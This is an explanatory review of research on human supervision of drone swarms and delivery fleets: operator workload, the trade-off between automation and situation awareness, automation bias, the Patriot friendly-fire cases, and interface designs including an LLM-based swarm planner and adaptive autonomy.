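The researchers did not find the "pull-down effect" they had been looking for, in which one unreliable machine makes people distrust all the others. The pilots kept trusting the reliable drones, which suggests that they could limit their extra checking to the drone that needed it. Higher trust also correlated with lower workload, although this does not establish which caused which.

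The result may not carry over to a swarm. A pilot can remember which of four drones has been misbehaving, but would find this much harder with a hundred, especially if the software kept reassigning tasks among them. Lyons stressed that the sample was small and that other researchers need to repeat the study.

### Delivery fleets

Delivery companies want a few people to supervise many aircraft, an arrangement researchers call m:N, for *m* operators and *N* vehicles. Working with NASA's Langley Research Center, Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked ten people with drone experience to watch simulated deliveries by 6 and by 12 drones (*Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*). Average workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire was 8.81 with 6 drones and 10.26 with 12. If the number of drones had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of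 the time, just above the conventional 5% cut-off for statistical significance.

The experiment is weak evidence on whether doubling the fleet raises workload. Ten people are too few to rule out a real difference, and they watched videos without controlling anything. Some participants thought six drones were already too many, and one put "the cutoff" at four. If both fleet sizes felt overwhelming, the ratings might not rise much with the larger one. Each person also judged the task alone, so despite its title the experiment could not test how well a team of operators shares the load.

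Participants who trusted the automation more were more willing to let it handle departure, delivery and return. Their workload did not significantly predict how much they wanted to automate any part of the job.

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), a study by Oregon State University and the delivery company Wing, involved a much larger fleet. Six of Wing's professional pilots supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth, each for one hour with about 30 drones in the air and another with an average of 76. Julie Adams had also led the Fort Campbell study, but this time her team could use an eye tracker to estimate visual workload.

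The drones flew their routes and handled ordinary problems without help. The pilot watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and had to pause deliveries if either became dangerous. Each hour included one encounter with a single crewed aircraft, one with two, and a change in the weather.

Before analysing the measurements, the researchers built a model of how workload should grow with the fleet:

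workload = *a* × (1 + 0.5 × ln *n*)

Here *a* is the workload of monitoring one drone, *n* is the number of drones and ln is the natural logarithm. The curve flattens because people can scan a display more efficiently than they can inspect each object separately. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises the result by about 17%. If every drone added the same amount of work, the increase would be about 153%.

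Even this flatter curve overestimated workload. With the weather and aircraft encounters included, the model predicted average scores of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, both well above the overload threshold of 60. But the pilots' measured workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between conditions.

The eye-tracking data suggest this was because the pilots were mainly watching for other people's aircraft, and the number of those did not depend on how many drones Wing had in the air. About half of the pilots' glances went to the display of other air traffic, and only about a fifth to the display of Wing's own drones. When the fleet more than doubled, the traffic display's share of glances rose from about 45% to 54%, and the share for Wing's drones fell slightly.

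Adams, Sanchez and colleagues go too far in concluding that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. They had only six participants, and all six did the hour with the larger fleet second, so practice could have hidden some of the extra workload. Wing also helped design and run the evaluation, and it has a commercial interest in showing that one pilot can supervise many drones.

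The weather task gives a further reason for caution. Bad weather was the one event in each hour that should have made the pilots pause deliveries, and the team had told most of them roughly when to expect a weather update. Although their workload was normal, a few pilots were still running deliveries more than five minutes after the bad weather appeared, probably because they had not noticed it.

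The researchers nevertheless rate the pilots' situation awareness as good to very good. Two of their three test questions were about whether the pilot expected to change the system's status or operability soon, and the right answer was almost always "no". A pilot paying little attention could have done well on those two questions by always answering "no".

A later modelling study from the same university, *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion about fleet size. It modelled a pilot supervising a large delivery fleet over a city. According to the abstract, the number of aircraft accounted for a small part of the workload, and the other visual and cognitive demands of the job accounted for more. This should not count as independent confirmation of the Wing result, because a model's output depends on what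 its designers assume about each extra drone. If this model uses the same flattening curve, a small effect of fleet size is partly built in.

NASA's wider work on shared fleets gives mixed evidence on how much the number of aircraft matters. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*, a summary of a 2025 working-group meeting, lists communication requirements, ahead of the number of aircraft, as the main cause of changes in workload and performance in one set of operations. That fits the complaints of the Fort Campbell commanders. The Wing evaluation may therefore have made the job easier than usual, because the pilots did not have to talk to staff at the launch sites. But Aerospace America cites NASA Langley research suggesting that there are probably limits to how many aircraft one supervisor can monitor.

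### When the number of drones matters

Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears when we separate work on the whole fleet from work on individual drones. Only the work on individual drones grows with their number. Checking the weather or pausing all the drones with one command takes the same effort for 30 drones as for 300.

Wing's pilots did almost entirely fleet-wide work, which helps explain why doubling the fleet changed little. Hunt's participants had to keep track of individual drones, because any of them could be the one that vanished, and they became less accurate when the number of drones suddenly increased. Xu and colleagues note that operators of larger fleets have to alternate between individual drones and the wider mission, which can raise workload and weaken situation awareness. The Fort Campbell commanders moved from fleet-wide work to tracking individual drones.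 They were comfortable when they could address a building or a group, but struggled when they had to find out what had happened to particular vehicles.

The method of control can affect an operator's workload. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people rated their workload at 9.66 with a shepherding interface and 11.87 when they steered by remote control. How tightly the swarm held together made no significant difference.

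Even in a highly automated fleet, the operator's workload can grow with the number of drones if individual drones sometimes need help. Suppose that each drone needs one minute of help every ten hours. A fleet of 100 would then take up ten minutes of the operator's time per hour, which is easy to manage. If the drones were less reliable and each needed that minute every hour, the same fleet would create 100 minutes of work per hour, more than one person could handle.

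The number of drones and their reliability can also affect each other. When the Fort Campbell team launched the whole swarm at once, crowding caused more blockages, which the commander then had to deal with. The size of the swarm therefore contributed to the overload, since a smaller launch would have produced fewer blockages.

None of these experiments varied both fleet size and the failure rate of individual drones. The fighter-pilot study varied reliability but always used four drones. The Wing evaluation varied fleet size, but its unexpected events were weather and crewed aircraft, which do not become more common as a fleet grows. A better test would give operators 10, 50 and 100 drones at several failure rates, and measure both how busy they feel and whether they notice and correct the failures. The Wing team plans a second phase that varies factors such as area size and drone density,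 which would answer part of the question.

The evidence is thinnest for armed swarms. If a human must examine each target before a drone attacks it, the operator has to attend to drones individually, and this work doubles when the swarm finds twice as many targets. The commanders at Fort Campbell could direct about 100 vehicles partly because they were not asked to examine each target.

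## Does more autonomy help the operator or weaken control?

More autonomy often does both. Operators with more automation usually perform better and tend to report less workload while it works. When it fails, they tend to recover more slowly or less well, partly because they have stopped doing the tasks that kept them informed. Most of the evidence for this trade-off comes from students doing simplified tasks, and researchers still disagree about how far it applies to professionals.

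### The job that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. This is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching when hardly anything happens. To take over well, they need practised skills and knowledge of the current state of the process, both of which they used to get from doing the work by hand.

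Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer is given a job because it is faster or weighs more factors, a person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A swarm operator is in this position whenever software assigns a hundred drones within seconds. The software-operations blog Kitchen Soap (2013) adds that when people and computers work together, the people have to work at the pace of the automated part.

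The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) illustrates the trade-off with a fictional battle. An experienced operator is flying an armed drone towards enemy troop carriers. A colleague has just lost contact with a drone during a manual attack, but the operator's new model can finish an attack by itself if jamming cuts the radio link. The operator confirms a target, and the video cuts out several hundred metres before the drone reaches it. Only a teammate's feed from another aircraft shows that the drone hit the carrier.

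Autonomy kept that attack from failing when the link was lost, but the operator could no longer abort it or see what the drone was doing. Because the software could not tell friend from foe, the operator had to keep the autonomous mode off while flying over friendly troops. The agency's working group lists lower workload among the benefits and higher workload among the harms. Both seem right, since extra feedback helps while the link holds, but once it is lost the operator has to guess what the drone is doing.

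### Four functions to automate

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a scheme of four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different degree:

| Function | Example in a swarm |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Drones point their cameras at anything that moves |
| Analysing information | Software merges the sightings and estimates that one is a tank |
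| Selecting a decision | Software picks the tank as the next target and chooses a drone |
| Carrying out the action | The drone flies there and attacks |

For the third function, a less autonomous system lists some options. More autonomous ones recommend one option, carry it out if the operator agrees, carry it out unless the operator objects, or act first and report afterwards. Parasuraman and his co-authors thought designers could automate the first two functions heavily, but should limit automation of the last two where a mistake would have serious consequences.

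Aviation provides some support for looking at functions separately. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation working group on airlines whose policies used a single scale of automation levels. Several of these airlines dropped the scale after trying it, because pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations.

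### What 18 experiments found

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They used a correlation from −1 to +1, where +1 means that a measure rose with every increase in automation and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
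|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |

The researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The benefit in routine work is the best-supported result. The fall in workload narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance, and the fall in situation awareness narrowly met it. The method recorded only whether differences were significant, not how large they were, so the correlations show how consistent the effects were but not how much performance declined.

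The pattern was much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In these, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. The proposed explanation is that choosing an action makes people look at the evidence and form an expectation about what will happen next. An operator still has to do this when the software only highlights a suspicious vehicle, but if the software also chooses the response, the operator can agree without thinking about the vehicle.

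This is plausible, but the −0.90 rests on little evidence. The figures for individual experiments suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and both share authors with the meta-analysis. The critical step is therefore a hypothesis worth taking seriously in swarm design, but not an established law.

### Does the trade-off apply to professionals?

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt it. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Another was a multi-drone simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, in which automation had no effect on routine performance or situation awareness. A third, with air traffic controllers, found no effect on anything it measured. Only the fourth experiment, with airline pilots, showed the expected benefit in routine work.

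These four experiments don't refute the trade-off either, since only the one with air traffic controllers measured what happened after a failure. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a more realistic test, in which licensed crews carried out procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant with different amounts of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and neither workload nor performance after a failure changed as the lumberjack effect predicts.

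Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The fault was in the plant, where a valve failed to close. The software that guided the crew kept working.
- The test of situation awareness asked which readings mattered, and a well-trained operator could know that without knowing what the readings currently were.
- The operators themselves reported being more "out of the loop" with more automation, but the study gave this little weight.
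- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the gain with the loss.

The objection about the valve seems the most important for swarms. More automation may well help when a drone breaks a rotor and the swarm software still works properly, because the operator has time to deal with the drone. But if the software mistakes a bus for a tank, the operator has to notice the error. The nuclear experiment tested a failure more like the broken rotor.

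Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work. Other nuclear research suggests the opposite about situation awareness. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that the most automated procedures improved performance and reduced mental workload but left operators less aware of the situation.

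### Losing situation awareness

An operator who routes a drone by hand has to track where it is, what is near it and where it will be in a minute, and gains situation awareness as a by-product. When software takes over the routing, the operator can check the drone less often and spends the time on something else, so their knowledge of its situation gradually goes out of date. If the routing then fails, the operator has to find the drone, work out the software's planned route and identify what has gone wrong before acting.

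Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured the delay in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They had 204 students handle simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the decision to the student. For the other half, the software itself moved one of the aircraft out of the way. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

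Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to resolve a conflict that the software had missed, but they resolved about as many of these conflicts. A 12-second delay may not matter much in an air traffic sector, but a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about 180 metres in that time.

The problem should be worse when the software is reliable, because the operator has fewer reasons to check on the drones. It should also be worse when the operator's attention is divided among many drones, because there are more to lose track of. A busy swarm operator has both a high workload and automation. In a ship simulator, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues found that high workload and an autopilot each reduced the helmsman's situation awareness, and that the two losses added up.

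### Watching for rare failures

Checking takes effort, and nearly every check of a reliable machine finds nothing wrong, so people learn to check less often. When the machine does fail, how soon the next check comes is largely a matter of luck.

Operators seem to be influenced more by experiencing perfect or steady performance than by anything they know in theory about the failure rate. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in 1993 that people who had other tasks to do at the same time missed far more failures when an automated system had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. They caught nearly all the failures when monitoring was their only job, but a swarm operator almost never has only one thing to monitor.

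Checking less can be rational, because an operator with limited attention should focus on where errors are likely. The fighter pilots supervising one unreliable drone among four appear to have done this. But it means the reliable drones are checked least, which is a problem if one of them can kill somebody.

Boredom only partly explains why automation harms recovery, though researchers have often assumed that the cause is having too little to do. Griffiths and colleagues found that students did worse when they felt busier than usual. Each extra point of workload on a ten-point scale made them 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict, and each extra point of fatigue made them 1.40 times less likely. Students recovered better as their trust rose, perhaps because they had learned when to expect errors. An earlier study by the same team found that rising trust slowed people down, so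 the evidence is mixed and it is too early to treat high trust by itself as a warning sign.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, without adequate checking. Unlike poor vigilance, it can occur while the operator is looking straight at the evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of omission, where people fail to act because no alert appeared, from errors of commission, where they act on wrong advice.

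The machine usually gives its answer before the operator has formed one. The operator then looks for signs that the answer is right, and a blurred vehicle labelled "enemy" starts to look like an enemy vehicle. Agreeing takes one click, whereas disagreeing means finding a reason and perhaps explaining it to a superior. Agreeing also feels safer when the machine has been accurate in the past. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people wrongly agreed with automation more often when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

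The evidence is mixed on whether rushed or overloaded operators are more biased toward automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of software for pathologists, cites one experiment in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance. Reliance can also rise without an increase in trust, because people sometimes use automation they distrust when they have no time to do the work themselves.

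Automation bias does not appear in every study, and expertise seems to reduce it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants, who had little reason to check the advice carefully, on unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts doing their own kind of work.

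Some military evidence points in the same direction. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to identify a target, then offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public who had done the same exercise. The researchers think training may explain the difference but cannot prove it. The survey also took only 12 minutes, so it doesn't reproduce a long watch in which the algorithm has been right hundreds of times.

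### Four drones at four levels of autonomy

The experiment closest to swarm supervision is Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues' *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022). Their participants watched the camera feeds of four simulated drones, identified soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then chose a safe route for a convoy. The drones flew themselves and photographed possible targets. Each participant did four five-minute missions, one at each level of autonomy:

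- In the manual condition, the participant classified every target.
- With advice, the software suggested a classification, but the participant still had to select one.
- With consent, the software selected the classification and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- With veto, the software classified the target and filed it under "solved", where the participant could review it.

In every mission the drones overlooked two targets, and in all but the manual condition they also mislabelled two.

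| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 1 of 41 | 2 of 41 |

The consent and veto conditions gave significantly better identification, lower workload and less stress than the other two. Advice barely helped, because participants still had to inspect and classify each picture. One participant disliked "not having any control and just reviewing" in the veto condition.

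The identification scores combine the work of the person and the software, so the veto result is less impressive than it looks. The software found and correctly labelled 22 of 26 targets. If the score covers all 26, a participant who did nothing in the veto condition would have scored about 85%, roughly what people achieved by hand. The actual score of 88.5% means people corrected about one of the software's four errors.

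People corrected the fewest mislabelled targets and found the fewest overlooked ones in the veto condition. Rebensky and colleagues attribute this to complacency and favour consent as the best compromise. The evidence for choosing consent over veto is thin, though, because they report no significance test for the corrections and the two conditions did not differ significantly in identification, workload or stress. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the corrections. According to the results section, people missed more labelling errors at each higher level of autonomy, which would make advice better than consent, but according to the discussion, consent was best.

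The researchers also excluded six people as outliers on trust or distrust. Extreme trust might lead someone to miss errors, so the exclusions may have hidden some of the effect. The missions also involved labels, which people could correct afterwards, whereas an operator cannot undo a strike that an armed drone reports only after carrying it out.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known real case involves the Patriot, a US air defence system that detects incoming aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire on them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

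On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its identification equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen on the Tornado.

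The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, blamed a combination of factors. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, covering missiles from around the world and not just the threat from Iraq. The battery was operating on its own without all its communications equipment, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed if the crew had waited.

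On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how a commander ordered the launchers to be ready without ordering anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The people who approved the shot at the British Tornado had little to go on besides the software's own classification, so requiring their approval did not save the crew. By Scharre's account, nobody specifically approved the shot at the American F/A-18, and requiring approval might have saved its pilot.

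The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2005. It found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited defense against heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, missile attacks were few and widely spaced, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries had millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. The board recommended more operator involvement, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it.

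The Patriot crews were in a position close to that of a swarm operator who receives a classification, has no independent view of the target and must answer within a minute. The comparison is limited because the Patriot is not a swarm, and the failures of identification equipment and communications would have endangered the aircraft with a less automated system too.

### When manual control is worse

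A person doing everything by hand can also make fatal mistakes. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew, under stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports the narrower claim that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. In both accounts, the crew would have done better to trust the system. Rejecting an algorithm's advice when it is more reliable than one's own judgement is called algorithm aversion, and a policy that aims only to prevent automation bias could make it more common.

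Manual work also fails when it overloads the operator. The Fort Campbell commanders were most strained when they had to pick out and track individual vehicles, and Rebensky's participants chose wrong routes most often when the software didn't help them with classification. Taking functions away from the software would give a swarm operator more of this work.

Better automation can reduce the number of errors that get through even if operators check it less. Suppose software misclassifies 10 targets in 100 and an alert operator catches eight of the errors. Two get through. If an improved version misclassifies one target in 100, at most one error gets through, even if the operator has stopped checking. A drop in the share of errors that operators catch is therefore a poor reason to reject software that makes far fewer of them.

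However, the calculation assumes that the improvement holds outside the tests. The Patriot's classification criteria were designed to cover missiles from all over the world, and they worked badly where many friendly aircraft were flying. The calculation also treats every error as equally harmful, but a reliable system's remaining errors may be concentrated in unusual situations where a person would have been most useful. A flaw in software shared by a hundred drones can also affect all of them at once, while a tired pilot flying a single drone endangers only what that drone can reach.

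## Which designs lighten the load, and what do they cost in control?

Designers have four main ways to lighten a swarm operator's load: commands that cover many drones at once, displays that filter what the operator sees, autonomy that increases when the operator is struggling, and more people. Each takes some decisions or information away from the operator. Group commands have the best evidence, and adaptive autonomy creates the most serious problems for control.

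### Commands for the whole group

When an operator names a tactic, as the Fort Campbell commanders did, or marks an area on a map, the software chooses which drones go, by which route and in what order. The operator no longer makes those choices and rarely sees the options the software rejected. This loss of control is small when the choice is between two routes to the same roof, but larger when it determines which of two injured people a drone reaches first.

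Controlling a swarm as a group does not by itself reduce the operator's workload. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), 14 people continuously steered a simulated swarm with upper-body movements. They finished 19.4% faster than with an ordinary transmitter, but the study detected no difference in total workload, and physical demand was higher. The shepherding interface in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* took over the low-level steering and lowered workload ratings by about a fifth, although users still had to watch the group's shape and decide when to change commands. Most of the reduction in workload seems to come from handing over the steering, which also means giving up some control.

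### Plain language and a language model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of plain-language control, in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*. Their system combines a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, with temporal logic, a formal notation for rules about the order of events. One rule puts rescuing casualties ahead of fighting major fires. When the robots find a fire or a casualty, the language model proposes sequences of steps that should follow the rules, and a scheduler assigns the steps to robots. The operator can correct the labels on camera images, discuss a plan by voice or text, reassign robots and draw areas to explore.

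Eighteen volunteers, three of them with relevant expertise, planned simulated emergency missions by hand and with this system. With the system, the average number of interventions fell from 3.49 to 0.79, and non-specialists' planning time fell from 101 seconds to 48.

The volunteers also reported less workload, but the paper is inconsistent about how much less. In the abstract, the 49% reduction is in "physiological stress", but in the results section it is in scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The results section also includes reductions of 11.5% and 11.2%, which seem to come from the skin and heart measurements. If so, the volunteers felt much better with the system, but their physical signs of stress improved modestly. The comparison was with fully manual planning, which is easy to improve on, so it doesn't show that plain language works better than picking a tactic from a menu.

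The volunteers' heart rate and skin response rose when a plan failed, for example when the robots couldn't find a resource they needed and the volunteer had to direct a search or ask the language model for another plan. Both stayed fairly steady when a plan ran without help. The system therefore removed much of the routine work but left the volunteers to deal with failures in plans they had not drawn up themselves.

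The low intervention count may also come partly from people who didn't know what needed correcting. Experts using the system intervened more often than non-specialists, 1.1 times on average against 0.3, and their plans scored 9.8 for quality against 9.0. Chen and colleagues attributed the difference to the non-specialists' unfamiliarity with the domain.

Removing the human check in a separate test lowered plan quality from 9.8 to 5.9 and the average number of finished tasks from 97.6 to 57.4. The system had labelled a container of disinfectant as a fire extinguisher in one example and toxic green smoke as a useful resource in another. Temporal logic can't catch errors like these because it checks the order of the steps, not whether the labels are correct. But planning took 15.2 seconds with the human check and 2.5 seconds without it, so a team in a hurry would be tempted to skip the check.

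The check also takes more attention than the paper's description of "sparse" oversight suggests. In a simulation with 40 flying and ground robots, one operator made 140 inputs in 11 minutes, or about one every five seconds.

*Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* (De Cubber and Doroftei, 2026), from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, proposes a more restrictive design. An operator might say "send two drones to patrol the perimeter". The software converts the command into a structured task only if it matches a task type the designers have defined. It then divides the work by simple rules, such as giving each drone part of the area, and checks for collisions, no-fly zones and drones that lack the right equipment. Before any drone flies, the operator sees a summary of the plan and can change or cancel it.

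This gives the operator a real chance to catch a misunderstanding, but the operator can only make requests the designers foresaw. De Cubber and Doroftei accept this limit because a system that understands a wider range of requests is harder to predict and may need more supervision. Their paper describes a concept and reports no test with users, so the expected benefit for workload is untested.

The US military is looking for a more flexible design. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered $100 million for software that turns a commander's voice, text and touch input into commands for machines (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*). The software should direct mixed groups of drones from different makers, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). Breaking Defense reports that it will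 have to adapt its plan to new information without further instructions, since jamming may cut off contact with the human. The commander's original instruction would then have to cover events the commander had not seen when giving it.

*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI's technology in the competition would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, with no role in targeting or in operating the swarm. A mistranslated command could still send every drone to the wrong place, and a commander who never saw the translation could not correct it.

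### Summaries and warnings

A summary display reduces the operator's workload by merging or hiding data. Longo gives the example of remote triage, in which drones help to sort casualties by urgency. The operator may see one category and one confidence score for each person, although movement, blood or dirt can make the underlying readings unreliable. The operator then has a decision to approve but little sign of how unreliable the readings may be. Being able to open the individual readings helps only if something prompts the operator to look.

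Warnings are the usual way to prompt operators. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) tested them with 21 people, mostly students, who watched simulated robots follow planned paths on a map. Each person did four sessions of two and a half minutes, with three or six robots and with or without a list of warnings beside the map. Every five seconds one robot began to stray. If the participant didn't steer it back within six seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped completely.

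With six robots, the median number of complete stops was two without warnings and zero with them. Warnings also led participants to react to a straying robot about two seconds sooner with six robots, but only about one second sooner with three. The total number of problems was the same for both group sizes, so the larger group mainly added more places to search, and the warnings removed most of that searching.

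But more than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to redirect robots. They watched the list, fixed whatever it flagged and lost their overview of the rest. In a real swarm, an operator would need that overview to notice a problem that the software has missed. The experiment didn't test this, because its warnings flagged every straying robot. The evidence for the lost overview also comes from interviews rather than a measurement.

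Participants also rated the robots as more capable when there were six. This was partly reasonable, since each robot strayed half as often. But several participants said that robots had corrected themselves only because the participants were too slow to step in. An overloaded operator could come to trust a system partly because they don't reach its problems in time.

A buzz or a flashing icon can get an inattentive operator's attention, but the operator still has to work out what is happening. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual displays, touch signals and a combination of the two with 18 people supervising ground and aerial vehicles. Awareness differed between the vehicle types because the situations with one type were more demanding and people understood them less well, not because people had less attention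 to give.

### Explanations

Some designers try to supply that understanding by having the software explain what each drone is doing. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed people five 90-second recordings of a simulated search by four drones. A drone might report that it had detected mist and was flying lower and slower. The detailed version added the reasons and some video frames. Seventy-eight online workers each watched one recording, and seven people with drone experience watched all five.

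When two drones reported events at once, 64% of the online workers understood both events when given brief explanations, compared with 48% when given detailed ones. This suggests that brief explanations work better under time pressure, but with about 16 people per recording, the difference is only two or three people. Simultaneous events also appeared to increase workload. The median rating was 66 to 72.5 for recordings with one event and about 85 for the two recordings in which two drones reported events and one was wrong.

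Few participants checked the explanations when they were busy. More than 80% looked at the video, or wanted to, when a single drone reported something, but only about 20% said they had looked at both videos when two drones did. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it, and five of the seven experienced participants accepted that a person was there.

In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment, a short explanation next to a video feed was not enough to make most people notice a false detection. They conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but every recording included some kind of explanation, so they had no comparison to support this.

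To reduce the load, the researchers' display gave a detailed explanation only when the drone's confidence was low, so operators would get the least help with confident mistakes. In one recording, a drone reported with high confidence mist that wasn't there, and the display left out the detail. The researchers also recommend giving priority to actions that could jeopardise the mission. That seems a safer rule for armed drones, since a confident system can still choose the wrong target.

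### Autonomy that adapts to the operator

With adaptive autonomy, software estimates how hard the operator is working and takes over some tasks when the load gets too high. Making this estimate can require a lot of equipment. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), people supervising one simulated aircraft wore a chest strap, motion trackers, an eye tracker and armbands that recorded muscle activity, while microphones picked up their voices and room noise.

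Longo cites studies in aviation, robotics and neuroscience suggesting that this kind of monitoring can help prevent overload and fatigue. STEADFAST, the Dutch research project for which Longo wrote the report, is still exploring how to use it with swarm operators. Trying it is reasonable because people don't always notice when they are struggling. In the experiments by Hunt and colleagues, participants made more mistakes after a large increase in swarm size but didn't report more workload.

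Software that takes over when the operator is overloaded reduces the operator's authority when events are hardest. Suppose a swarm needs the operator's consent before each strike. Two possible targets appear close to civilians, and the operator slows down to compare the images. Their heart rate rises, the software classifies them as overloaded, and it switches from asking for consent to acting unless the operator objects. If the operator is still comparing the images and hasn't responded, the strike now goes ahead.

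Physiological signals are poorly suited to preventing this. A person thinking carefully about a difficult decision may show much the same signals as one who can't cope. At Fort Campbell, the workload algorithm had trouble even distinguishing stress from physical effort. Operators may also take time to feel relief. Hunt's participants tended to report extra workload after a swarm had shrunk slightly. Software that treated this as continuing overload might take even more away from the operator.

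A safer version would take over tasks other than the one straining the operator. While the operator studies the two targets, the software could handle batteries, routes and the search of the next street, and hold the strike for the operator's consent. It could also slow the mission down by having drones circle or land. Waiting uses up battery and may let a target escape, but it gives the operator more time to decide instead of taking the decision away.

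### Objections to monitoring the operator

Longo raises four objections to adaptive autonomy based on physiological monitoring. They come from a literature review and describe risks, not effects measured in swarm operators.

- **Surveillance.** An organisation may collect data to detect fatigue and later use it for promotion, discipline or fitness checks. Operators in a hierarchy may also find it hard to refuse.
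- **Asymmetric transparency.** The software reads the operator's body, but the operator may not know why the level of autonomy changed or which signal triggered the change. This can lead to over-reliance or leave the operator unable to intervene properly.
- **Loss of moral skill.** People learn to make difficult judgements by making them. If software takes over in the difficult cases, operators remain responsible for decisions that they rarely practise.
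- **Misreading atypical operators.** Models trained on neurotypical people may mistake another person's normal signals for stress or inattention. That person could lose authority over the swarm, or face closer supervision, for no good reason.

The loss of skill seems the hardest to prevent, because it can happen even when the system works as intended. Regular exercises in which operators decide hard cases without the software taking over would help, though they take time. Calibrating the system to each person could reduce misreading, but the organisation would then have to record more about them, which makes the surveillance problem worse.

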